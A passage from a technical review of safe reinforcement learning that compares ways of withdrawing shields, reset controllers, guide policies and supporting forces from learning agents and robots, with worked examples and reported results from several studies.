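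The description of Incremental also seems incomplete. Its best setting on the larger map was x = 4, where the formula gives a one-step reset for the first sixteen units. This should make Incremental nearly identical to the soft reset, yet the two scored 88.6% and 59.7%.

Sextro and Loos found it easier to design resets that keep the student safe than to decide where the trigger states should be. On a grid, an engineer can count tiles from the nearest lake, but a car's camera image has no equivalent measure. Too many trigger states can also make the goal impossible to reach, as happened on Frozen Smiley when the teacher stepped in within two tiles of any danger.

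### Later ways to set the schedule

Since CISR, researchers have mostly tried to avoid needing many tuning students. In *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, Toonen and Simão (2025) list two drawbacks of the CISR approach: it needs these extra students, and its narrow definition of safety doesn't allow small costs that a designer might tolerate. Their method uses no supervisor and no tuning students. The student practises on a series of seven increasingly difficult navigation tasks in which driving over a hazard incurs a cost. It moves to the next task once it has completed enough rounds of training with its expected cost under a threshold.

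The experiments measured safety by *constraint violation regret*, the sum over training of the amount by which the policy's expected cost exceeds the limit. With PPO-Lagrangian, a common algorithm, the adaptive series had lower regret on the three hardest tasks than a series with fixed switching times or direct training on the final task. Its return was slightly lower than that of direct training.

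If a teacher changes safeguards only when the student qualifies, the change may never happen. With two of the four algorithms that Toonen and Simão tried, most students never reached the final task. Likewise, a student that never meets CISR's thresholds stays under its first controller until training ends, and then loses all protection at once.

Another weakness of CISR is that its controllers have to override how the environment works. Changing the task avoids this. In *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025) begin with practice tasks that the student can complete at low safety cost, then favour tasks with high reward, and finally approach the tasks it has to master. They show why the order matters with a maze that has a hazardous area between the start and the goal. An earlier curriculum method that considered only reward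 moved the practice goals straight through the hazardous area, and its students violated the safety limit heavily during training. Across three navigation problems, only the method of Koprulu and colleagues reached zero safety cost and the highest median success rate every time. Of the methods that did so on at least one problem, it had the lowest regret. But it doesn't guarantee that the student avoids violations during training, because no supervisor intervenes, whereas CISR can prevent every violation if the engineer places the trigger states well.

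Other work varies the safety limit itself. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) adjusts a safety budget while the student trains and does not need a teacher prepared beforehand. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) tightens the constraints gradually. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), a trained policy takes over from the student according to a threshold that changes with the student's recent safety record.

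Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, keep the rescue but replace the teleport with a controller that tries to steer the robot back to a normal standing pose. The controller takes over when the robot leaves a safe region around that pose, and the region grows during training. The supervisor therefore intervenes in fewer and fewer states, as in the change from Narrow to Wide, but the change happens in many small steps. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, 8.7% of these rescues failed and ended in a fall.

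A rescue that lasts many time steps fills the training data with actions the learner did not choose. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore update the policy only on steps where the learner was in control, but still count the rewards from the whole episode. Given a ready-made recovery controller, their simulated robots fell 21 to 255 times less often during training than robots trained with standard PPO, and earned at least as much reward.

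Daneshmand and colleagues also prove a bound on the difference between the return with the recovery controller and the return the learner would get alone. This bound shrinks as the safe region grows. That would be a good basis for withdrawing the controller altogether, but they assume it stays on after training.

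## What happens when a shield is applied less and less often?

A designer can withdraw a shield through *random fading*. At each step, the shield acts with probability p, and otherwise the learner's own choice goes ahead, even if it is unsafe. The designer lowers p from 1 to 0 during training. Unlike the tuned schedules of Turchetta and colleagues, this method needs only one safeguard and no practice students.

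The learner does not see whether the shield is on. If it proposes action a in state s, it moves to state s′ with probability

$$P_p(s' \mid s,a) = p\,P_{\text{shield}}(s' \mid s,a) + (1-p)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$$

where P_shield gives the probabilities with the shield on and P gives the real ones. Every value of p therefore defines a slightly different environment with its own best policy, and a fade takes the learner through all of them. The usual proofs that a learning algorithm finds the best policy assume fixed transition probabilities, so they don't cover a learner in the middle of a fade.

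When the shield is applied at each step with probability p, a high p can also offer less protection than it seems to. If p is 0.9 and the learner tries ten unsafe actions in one episode, the chance that the shield stops all ten is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A designer can instead make one random draw per episode to decide whether the shield is on. With the same p, the learner then has full protection in nine episodes out of ten on average, and none in the rest.

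### The ledge with partial protection

Return to the robot that can take a detour worth 8 or a ledge worth 10, where it slips on one attempt in five. Suppose the supervisor now catches it with probability p and puts it back at the junction. Otherwise the robot falls, loses 100 points, and the episode ends. The value of always choosing the ledge satisfies

$$V = 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2\,\big[\,pV + (1-p)(-100)\,\big], \quad \text{so} \quad V = \frac{8 - 20(1-p)}{1 - 0.2p}$$

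| Probability of a catch, p | Value of the ledge | Episodes that end in a real fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 8.6 | 1.2% |
| 0.926 | 8.0 | 1.8% |
| 0.9 | 7.3 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | −2.2 | 11.1% |
| 0 | −12 | 20% |

The ledge and the detour are equally good when p is about 0.926. A robot that knew the exact values would always take the ledge above that point and never below it, so its behaviour would change abruptly even though the schedule is smooth.

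This makes the results during a fade hard to interpret. At p = 0.95 the robot actually falls in about one episode in eighty, which looks nearly safe. If the engineer removed the supervisor at that point, the robot would fall in one episode in five with the same policy.

The switching point depends on the penalty for a fall. If the penalty is L points, the robot switches from the ledge to the detour at p = L/(L + 8). For a penalty of 1,000 points this is 0.99, almost at the start of the fade, and for 10 points it is 0.56. Sometimes the robot never switches. If the penalty were 1 point and the detour were worth 7, the ledge would be worth 7.8 with no supervisor, so the robot would still take it when the fade ended. Fading teaches the learner to respond to the real rewards, so it learns the shield's rule only where the two agree.

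### How many falls does the lesson take?

A real robot has to learn these values. While the supervisor catches every slip, every trip over the ledge ends with 10 points, so only a real fall can give the robot evidence against taking the ledge.

In a linear fade over 1,000 episodes, p drops to 0.926 after 74 episodes, and the ledge becomes the worse choice. By then, a robot that has taken the ledge every time has had 0.7 real falls on average, and about half of such robots have had none. The robots that haven't fallen have no reason yet to change their behaviour. By episode 160, about 95% of the robots that always take the ledge have fallen at least once.

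The effect of one fall depends on how fast the robot learns. If it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, the first fall lowers its estimate for the ledge from 10 to −1, and the robot abandons that route. If it moves only a hundredth of the way, the estimate drops to 8.9 and the robot takes the ledge again. A robot that averages all its past results adjusts even more slowly, because each safe episode under full supervision counts as much as a recent fall. After 500 fully supervised episodes, it would keep taking the ledge until roughly episode 365 of the fade, and fall about 16 times.

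A slower fade does not necessarily mean fewer accidents. If the fade lasts 10,000 episodes, the ledge remains the better route for 740 of them, and even a robot with perfect knowledge falls about seven times before switching. In a fade of 100 episodes, it would fall 0.07 times on average. But in the shorter fade, a robot that must learn from its falls typically first falls when p has already dropped to about 0.76, so it learns with much less protection.

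### A test in six grid worlds

Carr and colleagues compared random fading with sudden removal in six small grid worlds. In each one the agent has incomplete information. For example, it may see only nearby squares or get a noisy reading of its position.

| World | Task | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refuel | Drive a rover to the far corner, recharging on the way | It hits an obstacle or runs out of energy |
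| Evade | Reach an escape door | A faster robot catches the agent |
| Avoid | Reach the opposite corner | A patrolling robot catches the agent |
| Intercept | Meet another robot before it leaves | The other robot gets out through an exit |
| Obstacle | Leave a maze from an uncertain starting point | The agent steps into a trap |
| Rocks | Collect a valuable rock and deliver it | The agent picks up a dangerous rock |

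The shield uses a partial model of the environment that lists which moves are possible but not how likely they are. It keeps track of every state the agent could be in and blocks any action that might lead from one of them to a bad state or a dead end. If the list of possible moves is correct, an agent behind the shield never violates the rule. Computing the shield took between 2 and 167 seconds per world.

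The main learner used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that plays a whole episode and then adjusts the policy according to the return. It trained for 5,000 episodes, the first 1,000 with the shield fully on. For the remaining 4,000, Carr and colleagues kept the shield on, switched it off at once, or faded it out. Another group trained with no shield. An episode can contain at most one violation, and the counts are averages over the six worlds.

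| Training condition | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Permanent shield | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Random fading | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, 63% of the training episodes ended in a violation. In the sudden-removal group, the shield prevented all violations in the first 1,000 episodes, so all 1,867 violations must have happened in the remaining 4,000, which is nearly half of the episodes after the switch. With fading, the figure is below 1%.

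The rewards followed the same order. Learners that lost their shield suddenly still earned more than learners that never had one, and learners with a fading shield earned about as much as those that kept it. Carr and colleagues attribute the advantage to how rare rewards are in these worlds. In Obstacle, an agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps, while a random agent with the shield reaches the exit after about 47. In Evade, random movement reaches the door in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it. The shield helps the learner find the goal, and the learner can still use what it learned about the goal's location after the shield is removed.

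Suddenly removing the shield did less damage in the grid worlds than in Snake, where Könighofer and colleagues found that a policy trained behind an ordinary shield did worse in unshielded tests than one that never had a shield. But they tested the Snake policies without further training, whereas the grid-world learners had 4,000 more episodes to recover. Unshielded learners were also easier to beat in the grid worlds, because some never learned the task. In Avoid, for example, an unshielded learner settled in a corner out of the patrols' reach, where it was safe but averaged a reward of −100, against a possible 991.

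According to the study's abstract, shielded agents "remain safe after initial learning", so a designer can eventually disable the shield. The 502 violations after sudden removal contradict this claim, and only the result from fading the shield supports it.

### What made fading work?

The 27 violations are surprisingly few. If the learners with a fading shield had kept trying unsafe actions in nearly half of their episodes, as the sudden-removal group did, a linear fade over just 200 episodes would have let through more than 40 violations, and thousands of unprotected episodes would have followed. So if p did reach 0 well before training ended, the learners must have changed their behaviour early, while the shield was still acting most of the time.

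But the learner may not learn from real violations alone, since 27 were enough where 1,867 were not. One possible reason is that a learner with a fading shield still completes most episodes successfully, so its few crashes correct a policy that already works. A long run of crashes after the shield is suddenly removed could ruin that policy. Carr and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Another possibility is that the learners received a separate penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, an earlier version of the study by Carr, Jansen and colleagues, describes the smooth transition in two ways. In the explanation of the method, the learner gets an immediate negative reward whenever it takes an action the shield would forbid, and this penalty shrinks over time. In the results, the shield acts with a probability that falls from 1 to 0. The published version keeps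 the falling probability and adds that it "will allow negative rewards" for forbidden actions, which might mean a separate penalty or just the ordinary consequences of an unsafe action.

A penalty matters because it lets the agent learn from every forbidden action, even when no accident follows. In Evade, the actions that the shield blocks very rarely lead to a collision. If the chance were 1 in 100, an agent with neither a penalty nor a shield would have to take such an action about 100 times for each collision it learned from.

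The speed of the fade is also unclear. Carr and colleagues write that they reduce p "by learning rate α", but do not give α or say how often they apply it. The appendix lists a learning rate of 0.03 for the neural network. If they subtracted 0.03 from p after every episode, the shield would be gone in 34 episodes. If they did so only at each evaluation, once every 100 episodes, the fade would take 3,400 episodes and fill most of the remaining training. A fade of 34 episodes is close to sudden removal, so such a large gap in violations would be hard to explain without a penalty.

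The paper also does not define "after learning". The permanent-shield group has no violations in that column because its shield was still on, so the column does not compare four unshielded policies. The description of p falling to 0 suggests that the learners with a fading shield had no shield by then. If so, and if the column covers 5,000 episodes like the training, these learners violated the rule in 0.1% of episodes, compared with 10% after sudden removal and 20% for learners that never had a shield. That would be good evidence that they had internalised safe behaviour.

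Even once these learners no longer needed the shield, they would still need the partial model it uses. In the reward comparison, each learner also received a list of the states it might be in, which a program called a *state estimator* calculates from that model. Carr and colleagues note that a policy trained with this input cannot run without it, so they left the estimator on.

Fading also gives the learner more time under protection than a shield that disappears after episode 1,000. To measure the effect of the gradual schedule itself, an experimenter would have to compare it with a full-strength shield that stays on for the same total number of steps and then disappears. The experiment would also need one group with a fade but no penalty and another with a penalty but sudden removal. The published violation counts cover only REINFORCE and include no measure of variation between training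 runs. For deep Q-learning, the appendix gives reward curves for the fading comparison.

### Where the reward favours risk

The ledge example suggests that fading out a shield cannot teach caution where the real reward favours risk, and two of the grid worlds show how this can happen. In Refuel, Carr and colleagues varied the maximum episode length. When episodes were limited to 13 steps, an unshielded learner that risked running out of fuel often reached the goal, while the shielded learner went back to recharge and never reached it in time. The unshielded learner earned more reward despite its violations, but this advantage disappeared with longer episodes.

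In Obstacle, a dangerous move can look good because the learner is unsure of its position. At one point, an unshielded deep Q-learning agent estimated the value of moving south at roughly 784, compared with 733 for west, 687 for east and 606 for north. South scored highest because it was a very good move from some of the squares where the agent might have been, but from another it led towards a trap with a 1,000-point penalty. The agent went south twice and hit the trap. It was choosing by average reward, whereas the shield forbids any move that could end in a trap.

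### Removing the filter in one step

Two later projects removed a filter in one step rather than gradually, and added something else to the training. Yang and colleagues trained one policy with a filter and another with the same filter plus a reward term for respecting the safety condition, then tested both without the filter in 1,000 random environments. The policy trained with only the filter got much worse, while the other performed consistently well. This makes a penalty a more plausible explanation for the grid-world result, although a penalty for blocked actions only partly helped the learners in Snake.

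Gadipudi and colleagues trained their robots to imitate the filter's response in artificial near-collisions. On their hardest test scene, with three robots and four obstacles, a policy trained by implicit Q-learning without this imitation collided in 8.0% of episodes once the filter was off. When they ran that policy with 16 robots without retraining it, every episode had a collision. With imitation, 7.0% of the 16-robot episodes had a collision. Giving more weight to the reward and less to imitation raised the share of robots that reached their goals from 93.2% to 97.9%, but caused more collisions in the crowded scenes. These robots learned about danger from the filter's corrections, while a learner under random fading has to learn about it from accidents or penalties.

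### Keeping a fixed share of steps unprotected

To let the learner experience some real consequences, a designer can also set p below 1 and leave it there. On the ledge, the robot would eventually switch to the detour at any fixed value below 0.926. If a single draw decides whether the shield is active for the whole episode, the ledge is worth 10 in protected episodes and −12 in the others, so the robot switches when more than one episode in eleven is unprotected. Because p is fixed, the environment stays the same throughout training, so the usual convergence proofs apply again.

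In theory, a shield that only replaces actions does not need to be faded out. If it is applied with a fixed probability p below 1 and the agent keeps exploring, some unsafe actions will always get through, so Q-learning can meet the condition in Langlois and Everitt's proof and learn the best policy for the unmodified environment. The proof does not cover a supervisor that catches the robot, because catching it changes what happens after the action.

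If the shield is applied at a fixed rate, accidents continue for as long as the learner explores. For example, if p stays at 0.9 and the robot has learned to take the detour but still tries the ledge in one episode out of twenty, it falls about once every 1,000 episodes. Fading the shield out leads to a higher accident rate at the end if the learner has not learned the rule, but training at a fixed rate never reaches the conditions the learner will face alone.

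Carr and colleagues tried a related scheme in the Obstacle environment. With a fixed probability, the agent picked at random from the shield's safe actions, and otherwise it acted without restriction. They present this as a way to guide early exploration without restricting every choice. They compared rewards but did not report violations.

Unprotected steps can also help correct a shield that may be wrong. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning (2026)* describes a shield that a program keeps re-estimating from new data during Q-learning. The learner has to explore both the actions the shield allows and those it forbids, and the paper describes a trade-off between safety and exploration. If the learner never tried a forbidden action, it would collect no direct evidence that the shield was too cautious about it.

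## How does a guide policy hand control over to the learner?

A guide policy can show the learner how to do the task, which a shield cannot. The designer has to decide which parts of an episode the guide controls and how to shrink its share until the learner controls the whole episode.

### The guide goes first

*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) has the guide policy control the start of each episode. At first, the guide controls almost the whole episode and the learner controls only the last few steps. As training continues, the learner takes over progressively earlier in the episode.

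The method's purpose is to help a learner find rewards, not to keep it safe. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with one right and one wrong action. A single wrong action ruins the attempt, and the only reward comes at the end. A learner that chooses at random succeeds about once in 2²⁰ (roughly a million) attempts.

An engineer may already have a policy that does the task moderately well, for instance one trained on recorded demonstrations. The obvious approach is to copy it into the learner and continue training. Uchendu and colleagues show that this works badly for algorithms that rely on a critic. The copied policy is decent, but the critic starts with random estimates, and training on those estimates soon ruins the policy. They therefore keep the guide separate:

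1. Run the guide alone and measure how many steps it needs on average to finish the task. This number is H₁.
2. In each episode, let the guide act for the first h steps and the learner for the rest. At first, h is at or just below H₁.
3. Train the learner on the data from these episodes.
4. Test the guide and learner together at regular intervals. When their score passes a threshold, reduce h to the next value on a fixed list.
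5. Continue until h is 0 and the learner acts alone.

In the 20-step task, suppose the guide can reach the last step. The learner then has to find the right action out of two, which takes a couple of attempts. After that, h drops by one, and the learner has to find one new action before taking the one it already knows. Repeating this lets it learn the 20 actions one at a time instead of all at once.

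Uchendu and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified form of the method. The proof requires the guide to visit the states that the best policy visits, at least 1/C times as often for some constant C, but the guide may choose poor actions in those states. In one version of their bound, doubling the length of the task multiplies the data needed by at most 32. For the learner that chooses at random, going from 20 steps to 40 multiplies the data needed by a million.

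In practice, Uchendu and colleagues used a relative threshold in the maze experiments. They shortened the guide's turn when the average of the last five test scores was close enough to the best average so far. They also tried different tolerances, with one training run per setting. Allowing a 15% drop lowered the average final score from about 70 to 54, while allowing a 5% drop made almost no difference.

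The tests in step 4 score the guide and learner together. If the guide still handles the first ten steps, a high score doesn't show how the learner would handle them. Only the last stage, with h at 0, tests the learner alone.

### Does the guide's share have to shrink in order?

Uchendu and colleagues compared the shrinking schedule with a version that draws h at random for every episode, so the guide's average share stays the same throughout training. The simulated tasks had a four-legged robot cross a maze or a robot arm pick up objects. Maze scores are averaged over 20 training runs, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Grasping figures are success rates in percent over three runs.

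| Task and earlier data | Same algorithm without a guide | Shrinking guide | Random guide length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, 10,000 recorded steps | 0.1 | 16.7 | 3.8 |
| Medium maze, 100,000 recorded steps | 32.8 | 86.7 | 56.2 |
| Medium maze, 1,000,000 recorded steps | 92.8 | 91.1 | 87.8 |
| Grasp any object, 20 demonstrations | 0 | 91 | 89 |
| Grasp a chosen object, 20 demonstrations | 29 | 54 | 53 |
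| Grasp a chosen object, 2,000 demonstrations | 15 | 52 | 57 |

The guide helps most when there is little recorded data, and the learner can far outperform it. With 20 demonstrations, a policy that simply imitated them lifted an object in 19% of attempts, and the learner it guided reached 91%. But a guide doesn't always help. On a door-opening task for a robot hand, with the full set of recorded data, the score was 50.2 without a guide and 28.5 with a guide whose control gradually shrank.

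The shrinking schedule clearly beat random lengths in the mazes with limited data. In grasping, learning was faster at first with the shrinking schedule, but final performance was about the same. Uchendu and colleagues suggest that the guide helps mainly by bringing the learner to useful states, and that the order of the lengths matters less. Sextro and Loos found something similar with reset controllers, where a well-chosen fixed reset did better than the staged schedule.

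### What this order means for safety

Jump-Start RL has no cost signal, and nothing protects the learner once it takes over. If the most dangerous part of the task comes last, the learner has to start with that part while it is still untrained. In Lunar Lander, for example, the guide would fly the craft down and hand over just above the ground.

The guide acts only before the learner, so everything after the hand-over results from the learner's own actions. This helps when the supervisor will later be removed, because the learner doesn't come to favour dangerous states from which the guide would have rescued it. Each reduction in h, the number of steps the guide takes, is also small, so by the last stage the learner has already practised everything except a short stretch at the beginning. It may, however, leave that stretch in a slightly different state than the guide did.

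### A guide that knows only how to stay safe

In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) assume that a robot first trains in a laboratory or simulator where accidents are acceptable, before its task is known. This training produces a *safe guide*, or SaGui, which then helps to train a student on the real task, where accidents must stay within a limit.

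The guide learns only from the cost signal and never sees the later task's reward, so it could avoid cost by standing still. Yang and colleagues first gave it a bonus for varied behaviour, which produced a guide that was safe but covered little ground. When they added a reward for the distance it moved at each step, it explored much more widely. Neither bonus depends on the later task, so one guide can serve many students.

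A guide that is safe in the laboratory is also safe on the real task if actions have the same expected cost in both places and the laboratory's cost limit is at least as strict as the real one. In the experiments, the real task differed only by an extra sensor that located the goal, and the guide did not use that sensor. Both conditions therefore held by design, which would be hard to arrange with a simulator and a physical robot.

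### How strongly the guide pulls

The guide influences the student even when the student is in control, because the student gets a bonus for choosing actions that the guide would be likely to choose:

$$r'_t = r_t + \lambda \,\log \pi_{\text{guide}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here r is the task reward and λ is a weight. Suppose the guide would brake with probability 0.9 and accelerate with probability 0.01. The logarithms of these probabilities are about −0.1 and −4.6. With λ = 1, the student's penalty for accelerating is 4.5 points larger than for braking. With λ = 0.1 the difference is 0.45 points, and with λ = 0 the guide has no influence.

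The same λ is the penalty per unit of cost in the student's learning algorithm, a version of soft actor-critic. It rises while the student's expected cost is over the limit, as the penalty per rescue does in CISR, and falls otherwise. The pull therefore weakens as the student becomes safe and strengthens again if the student becomes unsafe.

The algorithm calculates this expected cost for the actions the student itself would choose, so having a cautious guide in control does not automatically make the student look safe, as long as the critic's estimates are accurate.

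Yang and colleagues also tested a fixed weight and one that fell linearly with time, in the simplest of their three environments. All versions were equally safe there, but the student improved more slowly with these two.

### Learning from someone else's driving

When two policies share control, some of the student's training data is off-policy, because it shows what the guide did.

Suppose a robot can choose between a detour worth 3 points and a bridge. Walking across the bridge earns 10 points, while running across it ends in a fall and a loss of 100. The guide always walks and the untrained student always runs. If the guide makes 95% of the decisions on the bridge, the average result is

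$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-100) = 4.5$$

A student that learns from this average will prefer the bridge to the detour until the guide's share drops below about 94%, even though it would fall every time it crossed alone.

SaGui's critics partly avoid this mistake. A critic estimates the value of going to the bridge using the action the student would take there, which is running, instead of the average of what happened. But it needs data about running to estimate how bad that is, and the more often the guide acts, the less of that data there is.

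The mismatch can also make training unstable. A neural network that learns from another policy's data, and builds its estimates on its own earlier estimates, can produce values that grow without bound. Researchers call this combination the *deadly triad*. To limit the effect, Yang and colleagues multiply every update by an *importance weight*:

$$w = \min\!\Big(\max\!\Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{behaviour}}(a \mid s)},\ 0.1\Big),\ 2\Big)$$

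A record has weight 1 if the student was in control. If the guide was in control and chose an action that the guide takes with probability 0.8 and the student takes with probability 0.2, the weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Keeping weights between 0.1 and 2 prevents any single record from dominating or having almost no effect, but introduces some bias.

The weight corrects how often an action appears in a given state, but not which states appear. If the guide never goes near a hazard, the student can't learn what to do there from the guide's data, however that data is weighted.

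### Two ways to hand over control

Yang and colleagues tested two rules for deciding who acts.

*Linear decay* follows a fixed schedule in which the guide's probability of acting starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after every round of training. At first, a separate random draw decides who acts at each step. As training continues, more and more episodes use one draw for the whole episode. A tenth of the way through training, the student controls only about one episode in a hundred from start to finish. Halfway through, control switches randomly between the guide and student from step to step in half of the episodes. The guide controls another quarter throughout, and the student controls the remaining quarter.

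In *control-switch*, the student starts every episode and keeps control until it incurs its first cost, when the guide takes over until the end. As the student learns to avoid costs for longer, the guide's share of control can shrink without a schedule. Yang and colleagues store the student's and the guide's data separately and take 75% of each training batch from the student's.

Under control-switch, the student acts first in each episode, whereas in Jump-Start RL the learner takes over for the last part. The control-switch student therefore practises the later parts of the task only if it reaches them without an accident.

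The guide also reacts only after something has gone wrong. This can work when a few small accidents, such as driving over a marked hazard zone, are tolerable, because the guide keeps the rest of the episode within the limit. It would not prevent a severe first accident, such as a robot falling off a ledge.

### Results in Safety Gym

The experiments used Safety Gym, a simulator in which a robot drives to a goal while avoiding hazards. In the *static* environment, a simple robot had to avoid one hazard in a fixed place. The *semi-dynamic* environment had a car-like robot, four hazards and four vases, with a new goal position in every episode. In the *dynamic* environment, eight hazards, a vase and the goal all moved between episodes. Every unsafe interaction had a cost of 1, and the cost limits were 5, 8 and 25. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps. Yang and colleagues trained each method with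 ten random seeds and regularly tested the student alone for 100 episodes.

| Who acts during training | Cost during training | Student tested alone |
|---|---|---|
| Control-switch | Within the limit throughout, in all three environments | Safe and successful in all three |
| Linear decay | Above the limit in the two harder environments | Worse, mainly in the two harder environments |
| Guide only (static environment) | Within the limit | Did not learn a safe, successful policy |
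| Student only (static environment) | Above the limit early in training | Safe and successful |
| Student with no guide at all | Above the limit at first, and never safe in the dynamic environment | Not safe in the dynamic environment |

The guide-only result shows that a student learns little by only watching the guide. That student had plenty of safe data, as well as the importance weights and the pull towards the guide, but never experienced the consequences of its own choices. The student that collected all its own data learned to be safe, but only after breaking the limit early on. Control-switch gave the student both safe data from the guide and experience of its own choices.

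Expert Guided Policy Optimisation, a rival method, shows a similar gap between safety during and after training. Its expert already knows the task, whereas SaGui's guide doesn't know where the goal is. With the expert ready to take over, training was safe and the combined reward was high, but the student alone was unsafe. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to their student's pull towards the guide. They also found that starting the student from a pre-trained policy, instead of training it separately, did not make it safer.

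Yang and colleagues think linear decay failed because the student collected too little of its own data early on. Another possible explanation is that linear decay transfers control on a fixed schedule, whether or not the student is ready. The comparison isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because control-switch also used the separate data stores and favoured the student's own data in training. Linear decay might have done better with those additions.

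Staying within the limit is a weak form of safety in the dynamic environment, because a limit of 25 allows the robot to incur costs repeatedly in every episode. The results also exclude the guide's own training, which is allowed to be unsafe. Yang and colleagues argue that this training effort becomes negligible if one guide serves many students, but they did not test a guide on several different kinds of task.

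### Weaning a student driver

In *Knowledge Transfer from Simple to Complex*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) withdrew a guide from a simulated car as it learned to change lanes on a three-lane motorway. They trained a teacher for about two hours in a simple two-dimensional traffic simulator, then used it as the guide for a student in Carla, a much more realistic but slower simulator. The student could stay in its lane, move left or move right. An attempt succeeded if the car drove one kilometre without a collision.

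At each step, a network trained with the teacher estimates the long-term value Q of the teacher's action and of the student's. The teacher takes over if

$$Q_{\text{teacher}} - Q_{\text{student}} > (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,n/3 - 10}}$$

where ε is 0.5 and n is the number of training episodes so far. At the start, τ is almost 1, so the teacher overrules any action that the network rates even slightly below its own. The required difference is about 0.02 after 20 episodes, 0.25 after 30 and 0.48 after 40. Training lasted 300,000 steps at 5,000 steps per episode, or 60 episodes, so nearly all of the change takes place in the middle third.

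Lowering τ also weakens a penalty on the student for choosing differently from the teacher, and a rule that lets the teacher's examples change the student's policy more than the student's own examples do. When τ reaches 0, the student trains with ordinary PPO.

Zhou and colleagues call this process *weaning* and state that the probability of intervention eventually falls to 0. The formula doesn't guarantee that, because the threshold stops rising at 0.5. Under their reward formula, cruising at 19 metres per second is worth about 6.5 points of discounted future reward. A collision would end the episode and lose that reward, so the network should rate an action that leads straight to a collision several points below a safe action. If the network's estimates are good, the teacher can still step in at the most dangerous moments after weaning. The interventions stop only if the student no longer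 makes choices that bad.

| Training condition | Success rate in tests | Average speed (m/s) | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, with weaning | 94.67% | 19.19 | 1.82 |
| Same method, without weaning | 80.08% | 18.74 | 3.73 |
| The teacher alone | 91.30% | 19.28 | 2.48 |
| PPO without a teacher | 83.83% | 19.36 | 3.18 |

Each student's result combines three training runs, with two test rounds of 200 attempts per run. PPO trained for 500,000 steps and the full method for 300,000.

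The student trained without weaning had few collisions during training, but in tests it did worse than its own teacher and worse than a student trained without a teacher. This resembles the Snake experiment, in which policies trained behind a full-strength shield did badly without it. The low success rate suggests that the teacher did not intervene in the tests, since correcting every doubtful move should have brought the rate close to the teacher's own 91%. Zhou and colleagues removed each of the method's four main components in turn, and removing weaning lowered the success rate most.

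In tests, the full method still failed in about one kilometre out of nineteen. Using a teacher did not make training collision-free either. Late in training, the method had roughly two collisions every 5,000 steps, which Zhou and colleagues estimate is only three or four kilometres of driving. Random exploration probably explains part of the difference between the training and test results.

The quality of the teacher still affected the student after weaning. A student whose teacher succeeded in 80.67% of attempts reached a success rate of 91.75%, while one whose teacher succeeded in only 66% reached 74.42%. Both students outperformed their teachers, but the second remained well below PPO trained without a teacher, although PPO had more training steps.

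The student's network also takes the teacher's suggested action as an input, so even a student that the teacher never overrules needs the teacher to be running, or some substitute for that input. Carr and colleagues' learners similarly depended on the program that estimated their position. In both cases, the supervisor remains part of the system after it stops controlling the learner.

The weaning schedule depends only on the number of episodes, so a student that is still unsafe after episode 40 loses protection as quickly as a safe one. A threshold that adjusts to the student's recent safety record, as in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, would avoid this.

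### Holding a robot up with less and less force

Robots that learn to walk can have physical support instead of a guide policy. In a simulator, a programmer can apply a force that holds up the robot's body, then reduce it during training until the robot is doing the original task with no added force. *Learning Symmetric and Low-energy Locomotion* (2018) compares such a force to training wheels.

A supporting force changes the outcome of the learner's actions, as a reset controller does. The force keeps a robot upright even when it leans too far forward, so the learner may come to rely on a posture that works only with support.

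Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Motion Skills with Adaptive Assistive Curriculum Force in Humanoid Robots*, describe the most elaborate scheme for preventing this. They train two policies together for walking, dancing and backflips. One controls the robot's joints, and the other, the helper, chooses a force and a torque (twisting force) to apply to the robot's pelvis. The helper can use simulator information that the robot's own sensors don't provide, such as the terrain and ground friction.

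Cao and colleagues reduce the help in several ways:

- The helper has a maximum force for each direction. When it uses clearly less than its maximum, the maximum shrinks by a fixed percentage.
- Once the robot has learned the skill, the maximum shrinks after every round of training, whatever the helper does.
- When the robot reaches 80% of the target for the skill, the helper starts to earn a reward for using less force.
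- At random moments, parts of the force switch off, so the robot sometimes has to manage without them.

The helper is rewarded for using less force relative to its current maximum. If it uses half of the maximum, the maximum shrinks, and the same force becomes a larger share of it. The helper then has to reduce its force again to earn the same reward, and repeating this cycle drives the force towards zero.

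The rule also raises the maximum if the measured force is clearly above it. This can only happen if the program measures the force the helper requests, because the force the helper applies can't exceed the maximum.

Cao and colleagues report that the method learned 30% faster than baseline methods, lowered failure rates by more than 40%, and produced policies that worked on a real robot without support. These results are for the whole scheme, including the helper's extra information and the random switching, so they don't isolate the effect of the gradual reduction.

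*FootQuery* (2026), a method for humanoid robots that climb stairs using a depth camera, has a more explicit schedule. A virtual spring pulls the robot's pelvis upwards, and a torque corrects its tilt. The upper limits on both fall in stages. To move to the next stage, the robot must survive at least half of its last 32 episodes. In nine out of ten episodes, the average force and torque requested must also be below 80% of the next stage's limits. If the robot's survival rate drops below a quarter, it goes back a stage.

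At stage 4, the limits are 70 newtons, enough to carry about 7 kilograms, and 25 newton-metres of torque. From there, or after 72,000 training steps at the latest, a clock takes over:

$$F_{\text{limit}} = F_0\,(1-p)^{1.5}$$

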